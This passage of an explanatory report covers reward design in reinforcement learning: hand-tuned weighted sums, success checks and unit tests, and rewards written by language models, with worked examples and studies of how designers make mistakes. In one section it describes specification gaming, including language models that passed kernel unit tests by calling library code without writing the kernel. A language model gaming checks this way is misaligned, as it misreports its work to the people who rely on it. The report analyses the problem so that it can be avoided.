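# Hand-engineered, hard-coded and AI-generated reward functions as ways to specify a skill

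## What a reward function specifies and where it can come from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score from a reward function. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk and grasp, to train programs that play board games and, increasingly, to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The system learns whatever behaviour the reward function scores highly, which may differ from what its designer intended, so the function's design matters. A person can build the function from several guiding terms and tune their weights, or write a direct check for success. A language model can also write the function.

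### The learning problem

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into an agent, which learns and chooses, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each discrete time step, the agent receives the current *state*, a description of the situation, and selects an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Their chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them in place. The state is the latest reading of joint angles and velocities, an action is a set of motor voltages, and the reward is +1 for each object placed, with a small deduction at every step for jerky motion.

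A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come in the attempt (an attempt is an *episode*). Usually later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that the agent's effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a rate of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. That is about two seconds for a simulated robot that acts fifty times a second. At this rate, a reward of 1 that is ten seconds away adds less than 0.01 to the robot's return.

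Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so training aims to maximise the *expected* return, the average over many attempts. The algorithm lets the policy act, records the rewards, makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable, and repeats, often for millions of steps. It also tries some new actions, because otherwise it could never improve on the first strategy that partly works. A *skill* is a behaviour that the trained policy can produce reliably, such as lifting a cube or fixing a bug.

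The scheme also applies to language models. The state is the problem plus the text so far, an action adds the next fragment of text, and the episode ends when the answer is finished. Often the reward arrives only then, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that this can leave a weak signal to learn from.

The designer's purpose enters this loop only through the reward. Sutton and Barto conclude that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Their own robot arm example arguably departs from this rule, since it deducts reward for jerky motion. The advice is sound within limits, but people who train robots routinely go against it, and a small experiment from 2009 helps explain why.

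### The reward and the task metric

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the measure its designer uses to judge the result. Singh, Lewis and Barto call this measure *fitness*, while others call it a benchmark score or a success rate. This report uses *task metric* for all of these.

Their test world was a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under them for 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, which copies fitness and rewards only being fed, did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 per step when the agent was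 hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. That difference was enough to make the agent go back and forth between food and water. Some other functions rewarded drinking too highly, so the agent spent far more time free of thirst but ate too little. The best function's advantage presumably came from faster learning. Given unlimited time, the algorithm converges on the best policy for whatever reward it has, but these agents had a fixed lifetime.

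So the best reward to train on can differ from the metric the designer cares about. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also separates the two, but does so to prevent a high reward from being mistaken for good conduct. Each environment in its suite of safety tests has a performance function that is hidden from the agent.

Singh and colleagues stated the choice of reward as an optimisation problem, which later authors call the *reward design problem*. Slightly simplified from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, it reads:

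$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(A(R))]$$

Here $R$ is one candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all candidates. The learning procedure $A$ trains a policy on $R$ in the chosen environment and returns that policy, $A(R)$. The task metric $F$ gives the policy a score, such as 0.8 for a robot that succeeds in eight of ten trials. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over random factors, such as starting positions and variation between training runs. $R^*$ is a reward function whose trained policies have the highest average score. The 2009 version also averages over a distribution of environments, and its $F$ scores the agent's entire history, including its poor performance early in learning.

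Because the formula includes $A$, a reward is only good for a given learner. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to write rewards, notes that the same reward can perform very differently when only the algorithm's settings change. Including $A$ also means that evaluating a candidate reward is computationally demanding, because it requires training a policy on that reward. The formula also takes $F$ as given, so if the metric omits something the designer cares about, the optimisation will not correct the omission.

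### Three sources

The three sources are three ways of settling on a member of $\mathcal{R}$.

A person designs a *hand-engineered reward* by combining several terms that guide learning, giving each a weight, and usually tuning the weights by trial and error. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated bodies, where the reward for a walking figure combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort. Such a reward is *dense*, meaning that it is nonzero at most steps. Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called *shaping*.

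A *hard-coded reward* skips the search and uses a success condition as $R$. The condition may be a goal flag in a simulator, a game score, a match with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or a unit test, which is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. For language models, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Most such rewards are *sparse*, meaning that the learner receives them only at rare events.

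An *AI-generated reward* is one whose code or scoring criteria a language model wrote. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the code-writing variety as "compiling verbal descriptions into executable reward functions". (Neural networks trained on people's preferences between answers are yet another source, and a large subject of their own.)

It is useful to distinguish hand-engineered from hard-coded rewards by their content. A hand-engineered reward contains guidance towards the goal, with weights that somebody had to choose, while a hard-coded reward contains only the test for having reached it. Authors often use the two terms as synonyms, meaning roughly that a person wrote the reward, and the vocabulary is loose in general. The *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), for example, calls experts' rewards both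 "human-coded" and "human-designed". *RDA* (2026), which presents an automated reward designer, groups a bare success flag and an elaborate shaped reward under "Human Design", although the two behave very differently in training. *RDA* itself treats the flag as the lower bound on performance and the shaped reward as a strong baseline.

The three labels can overlap because they describe different aspects of a reward. "AI-generated" refers to who wrote the reward, while "hard-coded" refers to what it encodes. Neither label specifies whether the reward is a fixed program or a new judgement made for each attempt.

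| Reward | Who wrote it | What it encodes | Program or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests from a programmer | Person | Outcome | Fixed program |
| Weighted sum for a walking figure | Person | Guidance | Fixed program |
| Reward code from a language model | Model | Usually guidance | Fixed program |
| Unit tests from a language model | Model | Outcome | Fixed program |
| Model-written criteria that a judge model applies | Model | Qualities of the outcome | Judgement |

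*medR* (2026), a study of rewards for learning treatment decisions from patient records, shows how much the last column matters because it uses a language model in both ways. In one variant, the model writes a Python reward function in a single pass, and that function then does the scoring. In the other, the model reads each patient's whole course and its outcome, and distributes +15 points for survival or −15 for death among the steps it considers crucial. Both rewards are AI-generated, but a person can read the first in full before training starts, while the second exists only as a series of individual judgments. Some systems fall between the two. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, have language-model agents build or select a separate reward function for each query.

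### One task, three rewards

*A Bird's-Eye View* explains its terms with the example of a robot that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. It splits the reward for this task into parts for reaching, lifting and holding. The code below is invented for illustration. It assumes fifty steps a second and an episode of at most ten seconds, which ends early if the robot completes the hold.

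As a hard-coded success check:

```
if |cube.height - target| < 2 cm:  timer = timer + 1
else:                              timer = 0
reward = 1 if timer == 100 else 0        # 100 steps = 2 seconds
```

Only the tolerance needs tuning. The check measures height and time but not whether the robot has grasped the cube, so it wrongly gives the full reward when the cube comes to rest on the robot's forearm at the right height. The reward is also very sparse. An untrained arm moving at random will almost never earn the 1, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

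As a hand-engineered weighted sum:

```
reach  = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(gripper, cube))
lift   = min(cube.height / target, 1)
hold   = 1 if |cube.height - target| < 2 cm else 0
reward = 0.2 * reach + 1.0 * lift + 2.0 * hold
```

Every movement towards the cube now earns a little reward, so learning can start at once. But the summed reward favours a robot that never finishes. At the target height, the sum is 3.2 per step. If the cube arrives there with 400 steps left, a robot that completes the two-second hold collects 320 and the episode ends. A robot that lets the cube drift out of the tolerance band for one step, just before each hold is complete, collects about 1,270. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap without closing it. Each term looks sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when they add up over time. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that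 shaping can change which policy is best in this way unless it takes a special form called potential-based.

As model-written code, in the style of the rewards that Ma and colleagues print, with exponentials and a labelled record of each component:

```
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, cube_pos, target_height, hold_time):
    reach  = exp(-10 * distance(gripper_pos, cube_pos))
    height = exp(-20 * abs(cube_pos.z - target_height))
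    bonus  = 5.0 if hold_time >= 2.0 else 0.0
    total  = 0.3 * reach + 0.5 * height + bonus
    return total, {"reach": reach, "height": height, "bonus": bonus}
```

If the simulator stores `hold_time` as a count of steps, this code still reads well and runs without error, but the bonus for a two-second hold starts after two steps, or a twenty-fifth of a second. A cube that only swings through the target height then earns it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that, for sparse, structured tasks, using a language model to write shaped rewards is better seen as debugging than as one-shot generation.

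An engineer could make the same mistake with units, and a model could write either version. The errors depend partly on the author and partly on the kind of reward, so a comparison that changes both at once is hard to interpret.

### Specification gaming and the standards of comparison

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many authors call it reward hacking. In their example, which is similar to the cube example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Gaming requires both a high reward and a failure to achieve the intended outcome, so a policy that fails and earns little reward is just badly trained.

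Three standards matter in comparing the sources. The first is *reliability*, or whether a reward produces the skill consistently across training runs and tasks. Results vary considerably between runs, so Ma and colleagues, for instance, train five policies on each final reward and average the results.

*Coverage of edge cases* is whether the reward function correctly scores unusual situations, like the cube on the forearm. The function can reward a wrong attempt (a *false positive*) or fail to reward a correct one (a *false negative*). Roy explains that gaps are so common because a designer pictures particular scenarios while writing the reward, and an agent that explores a large environment will end up in others.

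*Resistance to gaming* also depends on the learner. A gap in the reward does no harm if training never reaches it, but if it is easier to reach than the real goal, the policy can learn to exploit it instead. Krakovna and colleagues add that a stronger algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that has worked for years can stop working when the learner improves.

A deterministic checker removes one source of error, the unreliable scores of a learned reward model, but a model can still pass the test without doing what was intended. *TritonRL* (2025), on training models to write the low-level GPU programs known as kernels, describes models that passed the unit tests by calling ready-made PyTorch modules instead of writing the kernel themselves. *A Technical Survey* therefore goes too far in asserting that anchoring the reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates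 the risk of reward hacking", and it later warns of solutions that pass verification but fail to generalise.

The standards also conflict with each other. According to *A Bird's-Eye View*, a shaped reward may be easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's aim, while a binary completion flag may be well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Alignment is hard to measure because the hard-coded check often serves as the task metric too. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the sparse reward and $F$ are the same function. A policy that games such a check gets a perfect score on both the reward and the task metric, and the only way to detect this is to watch what the policy does or apply a measure that was not used in training.

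## Hand-engineered rewards: guiding terms, weights and trial and error

The weighted sum for lifting a cube is a typical hand-engineered reward. Its designer picks quantities that the simulator or the robot's sensors can measure, then decides how each enters the sum and how much weight it gets. Most of the documented failures come from adding these terms together.

### Building a weighted sum

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, provides a compact example. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write out the reward that its designers used to train a car:

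$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - 0.00002\,\Delta c$$

Each $\Delta$ is a change since the previous time step. The variables are the distance $d$ covered along the shortest route, in metres; the speed $v$, in km/h; the collision damage $c$, from 0 to 1; and the fractions of the car that overlap the pavement ($s$) and the opposite lane ($o$).

Choosing these variables requires some knowledge of driving, and the designer must also decide how the reward changes with each one. Another reward in the same collection includes the term min(speed, 10 − speed), with speed in metres per second, which grows until the car reaches 5 m/s and then falls. It also penalizes the square of the steering angle, so a sharp turn reduces the reward much more than a slight one.

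The weights have to put metres, km/h and damage on a single scale, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. In CARLA's reward, wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002, which the car makes up by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Moving fully into the opposite lane subtracts 2, the equivalent of two metres of progress. Good weights can also differ greatly in size. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which tests a tool for tuning rewards, uses the simulated landing game Lunar Lander partly because the weights in its default reward differ so much in scale that equal weights do not work.

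So designers tune their rewards by trial and error. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes the usual loop, in which the designer writes a candidate problem with its reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and, if the policy is not right, changes the reward and repeats. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent reward, and 15 had started from a reward somebody else had written. To evaluate a candidate, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric, but only two scored example trajectories (the states and actions in one attempt, in sequence), which requires no training. Thirteen had changed the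 reward because learning had stalled, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. The sample is small, but 92% is high enough that a larger survey would probably still find that most practitioners use trial and error.

### A bonus that the robot can earn twice

Suppose an engineer wants to train a robot arm to put a cube in a box. The arm gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task, which ends the episode. Random movements almost never complete the task, so the engineer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each grasp. The arm then gets a total of 1.1 if it grasps the cube once and finishes, but 5 if it grasps and drops the cube 50 times before time runs out. Training increases the total reward, so it will favour repeatedly grasping and dropping the cube over putting it in the box.

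Discounting does not fix this design. With a discount rate of 0.99, an arm that re-grasps every ten steps gets a total reward of about 1.04, counted from the first grasp. An arm that finishes 100 steps after its first grasp gets only about 0.47.

The engineer could fix this by making the bonus smaller. If an episode has room for at most 50 grasps and rewards aren't discounted, finishing the task earns more than repeated grasping once the bonus is below about 0.02. Doubling the time limit halves that threshold. A smaller bonus also provides less of the guidance it was added to give.

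Rewarding only the first grasp would remove the loop, but Wang and colleagues note that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which behaviour gets the higher reward. An arm that always grasps the cube and finishes the task 80% of the time would average 0.9. It would score higher than an arm that scoops the cube into the box without grasping it and finishes 85% of the time, although the second arm is better at the task.

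Loops like this have appeared in practice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

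### Potential-based shaping

What the cyclist's reward lacked was a charge for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

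$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the robot arm, let the potential be 0.1 while it holds the cube and 0 otherwise. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), each grasp adds 0.1 to the total reward and each drop subtracts 0.1, so fifty rounds of grasping and dropping add nothing.

The same cancellation happens for any potential and any path. Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

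$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with each sign, and cancels (a telescoping sum). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. From a given starting state, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the best one is still best. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, which removes the last term if the potentials are bounded.

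The condition on final states is easy to forget. If time can run out while the arm is holding the cube, and that final state still has its potential of 0.1, the arm keeps a reward of 0.1 for holding the cube until the end.

Klassen's lecture states the result for single decisions. Under any policy, shaping lowers the value of taking an action in state $s$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This amount is the same for every action available in $s$, so shaping cannot change which action has the highest value. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. As a converse, Ng and colleagues proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

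The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is the return the best policy would earn from there. Finding this value amounts to solving the task, but a designer can approximate it. Ng and colleagues tested a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and attempted moves succeed 80% of the time. A sensible estimate for a state in this grid is −d/0.8, where d is its distance to the goal.

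### Why designers rarely keep to it

Shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy may still not help a learner find it, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two learners using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. One received potential-based rewards, and the other received no shaping rewards but started with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimates. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates, and under almost all the usual rules for picking actions they choose in the same way. Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. Good initial estimates save time, but if they are too low, the learner may need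 time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once.

Discounting causes a subtler problem when states vary continuously. Suppose a small step towards the goal raises the potential from 5.00 to 5.02. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the extra reward is $0.99 \times 5.02 - 5.00 \approx -0.03$, so the learner is penalised for progress. Subtracting 10 from every potential changes the extra reward for this step to about 0.07, but a step of the same size away from the goal then also earns about 0.03. The telescoping sum still holds, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but the step-by-step guidance is poor. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this limitation and show that a well-chosen constant shift can still make shaping more effective.

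A more basic obstacle is that the method adds guidance to a true reward, which the designer must have written separately. According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems in practice have only one reward function, which is already shaped. He adds that users often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner keeps a table of states, whereas most current systems use a neural network. Some popular terms also do not fit the formula, such as a penalty for steering or motor effort, which depends on the action and not only on the states before and after it. I suspect that convenience is also a large part of the reason designers don't use the method, since adding 0.1 for a grasp takes one line of code and usually seems to work.

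### Rewards tuned to one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward found by trial and error with one learner also works with another. They used Hungry Thirsty, their adaptation of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. The task metric is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each episode lasts 200 steps. Eating removes hunger for one step, and after the agent drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step.

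A reward function is again four numbers, listed here in the order *hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither*. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the functions that obviously reward the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

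They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on a smaller set of 107 rewards.

| Comparison | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount rate 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
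| Discount rate 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A reward's performance in one setting thus gave almost no information about its performance in another. With only ten runs per reward, noise must account for part of this, so Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] scored between about 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount rate of 0.99 and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8, a difference that noise does not explain.

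The comparisons between discount rates are somewhat harder to interpret than those between algorithms. Changing the discount rate can change which policy is optimal under a given reward, so some rewards may have failed because they no longer described the task, rather than because they were hard to learn from. In the algorithm comparison, the discount rate stayed at 0.99 and all 107 rewards describe the task correctly, at least in easy layouts.

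The best reward at a discount rate of 0.99, however, was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and it did at least as well at 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that ranked first at those rates. It ignores thirst and is just the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, which leaves the order of policies unchanged when episodes have a fixed length. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. At a learning rate of 0.25, though, a reward with a different shape clearly beat the rescaled metric. The reward that carried over best was the least engineered, but this is a tiny world in which agents can learn from the plain metric.

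### Thirty experts and a grid

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to solve the same task. They recruited the participants at four US research universities, and all had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Most were students, 17 of them doctoral. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents each received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the remaining 18 got a four-by-four one.

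Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain metric, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions.

To test whether a submitted reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues computed its optimal policy, so the result didn't depend on the quality of the learner. They then checked whether that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the optimal policy for the plain metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, since a valid reward had to work in every layout. Many of these designers had probably tested mostly in a layout where their rewards happened to work. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather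 than as its definition.

The study's other headline figure is that 68% of experts overfit their reward to their algorithm or its settings. That is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if one of the designer's own discarded rewards beat it by a wide margin under any one of three standard algorithms. One participant, for example, discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This test gives each reward three chances to be counted as overfit, and when Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the figure was 11 of 24, or 46%. By either measure, a large share of the participants discarded a reward that would have worked better with other algorithms.

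### Judging each step on its own

The 53% is more worrying, because a better learner can't fix a reward whose best policy is wrong. Booth and colleagues recorded the participants thinking aloud, and the transcripts point to a common cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and then assigned numbers in that order. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, because that is best, and −1 to being both, because that is worst. This participant considered being free of thirst better than being free of hunger, and the resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

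These rewards rank individual moments reasonably, but the algorithm maximises their sum over time, and an agent that stands at the water and drinks collects 0.3 on almost every step. In a four-by-four grid with food and water nine steps apart, the walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 if the trip goes well. The agent then eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty again, which earns 10. The walk back, hungry and thirsty, loses 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas 28 steps at the water earn up to 8.4. On many trips the agent would also get thirsty before it reached the food. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, which scores zero on the task metric.

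The problem is the reward of 0.3, which the agent can collect at every step without risk. It looks harmless because it is well below the 1 for the best situation. The same kind of mistake makes the cube drift in and out of its target band and the arm re-grasp.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant still submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 in that state. Since knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent it, it helps to add up the returns of a few whole trajectories before training, as Knox and colleagues did for self-driving cars.

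### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that use reinforcement learning for driving. These included every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when they started, plus some from respected venues devoted to driving. They "arbitrarily designated" ten as focus papers and pieced together the full reward and task for each, usually by corresponding in detail with its authors. The ten are not a random sample, though a lighter reading of the other nine suggested similar problems.

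They then applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving and not only for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers shape the reward; none of the 8 focus papers among them discusses a guarantee |
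| Preference order | Does a drive that everyone considers worse earn more? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does the reward accept before staying parked is better? | Far too many in all 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Do trained policies misbehave in a way that the reward pays for? | One mild case: a racing car that always keeps to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
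| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice, such as collisions and repair costs? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until the learner did well? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The check on preference order compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. For CARLA's reward, Knox and colleagues assume a one-kilometre route. The crashing car gets 500 for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Its total is about 501, while the parked car gets 0. Discounting would not put the parked car ahead, because the crashing car's penalties come after its rewards.

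Two rewards did rank the parked car higher, and the check on risk tolerance shows how narrowly they passed. One trains a car to cross an intersection. It pays 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. By the estimates of Knox and colleagues, a successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. Driving and waiting are equally good when the probability $p$ of success satisfies

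$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.83$. The reward therefore favours driving over waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. Over such a short crossing, that is one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward that passed, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at about 1 km per collision. According to Knox and colleagues, it would still approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

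These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But the gap is too large for better assumptions to close.

A designer might set low penalties deliberately, since an agent that loses too much for each crash early in training soon learns not to move at all. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both remedies require the designer to decide the true value. A low weight that helps early in training becomes dangerous if the designer keeps it as the final measure of good driving.

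The shaping terms in the 13 papers include rewards for passing other cars and penalties for changing lanes or for steering away from straight ahead. Each is a decent rule of thumb with obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Most of the eight focus papers with shaping judged their trained policies by measures other than the return. This makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because it had learned what the reward encouraged.

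Blatant loopholes are probably nearly absent because trial and error catches them, an explanation Knox and colleagues also offer. A designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward. Trial and error is much worse at catching faults that the designer would have to calculate, such as a reward that treats a crash rate of one in six as acceptable.

Only one of the ten focus papers fully described its reward, discount rate, termination conditions and time step. Readers need these details to do the arithmetic above. The time steps in these papers ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and a penalty of 0.1 per step is sixty times as severe per second at the shortest time step as at the longest. Whether a crash ends the episode also affects how much later reward the car loses by crashing.

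### What hand design does well

That arithmetic was possible because the rewards were short sums of named quantities. Anyone who can read CARLA's formula can see, before any training, that it barely penalizes damage. With the simplest hand-written rewards, the return is also easy to interpret. Knox points out that if a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches its goal, its return is minus the time it took.

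Experts also know which variables matter. The strictest of the nine driving rewards multiplies its collision penalty by the square of the speed plus a constant, so it penalizes a fast crash far more than a slow one, much as a fast crash does more damage on a real road. Another reward uses the simulator's information about traffic lights and obstacles to set a desired speed at each moment. The car does not have this information when it drives by itself, but the reward uses it only during training.

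Known limits are also easy to write into a reward. In one paper, the reward for speed stops increasing at the speed limit, so driving faster earns nothing extra. A cap like this is more reliable than a penalty, because if the penalty's weight is too small, the agent still gains by breaking the limit.

Choosing the weights remains the weak point, and some recent work tries to replace the guesswork while keeping the reward a readable sum. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that helps a non-expert turn a task description into fundamental objectives, and those into outcomes the system can measure. The procedure then selects the terms and fits the weights by asking the person which of two outcomes they prefer. Other work has a language model write the reward. *RDA* reports higher success rates for model-written rewards than for human-written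 ones on ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Designers can also avoid choosing weights by rewarding only success.

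## Hard-coded success checks: goal flags, answer matching and unit tests

A hard-coded reward keeps only the test for success, without the guiding terms. In robotics, this test is often a distance threshold. The simulator gives a reward of 1 if the cube is less than, say, 5 cm from its target, and 0 otherwise. A game already keeps a score, so the designer can use each change in the score as the reward. For a mathematics problem, a checker extracts the final answer from the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the known answer. For a programming task, a checker runs the model's code against a suite of tests and usually gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

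A check like this defines the goal but not the method. The arm can push the cube or carry it, and a program can use any algorithm that returns the right values. The designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh collisions against metres of progress, and the arm can't build up reward by grasping the cube repeatedly, since there is no bonus for grasping. However, a near miss gets the same reward as doing nothing.

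### Waiting for the first success

Suppose an untrained arm pushes a cube to a random spot on a table one metre square. The chance that the cube stops within 5 cm of the target is the area of a circle with that radius, π × 0.05², or about 0.8%. The arm succeeds about once in 127 attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

Now suppose the arm has to grasp the cube first, and random movements achieve this once in a thousand attempts. The chance $p$ of success falls to about 0.0000079 per attempt. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 7.6% for 10,000 attempts. The arm learns nothing until its first success, which takes about 127,000 attempts on average, or 15 days at ten seconds each.

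Doubling the threshold to 10 cm would make success four times as likely, but it would also reward less precise placement. The threshold both defines the goal and affects how fast the arm learns.

Language models start from a better position, because they have already learned from large amounts of text and can solve some problems before this training begins. Researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describe the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

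$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

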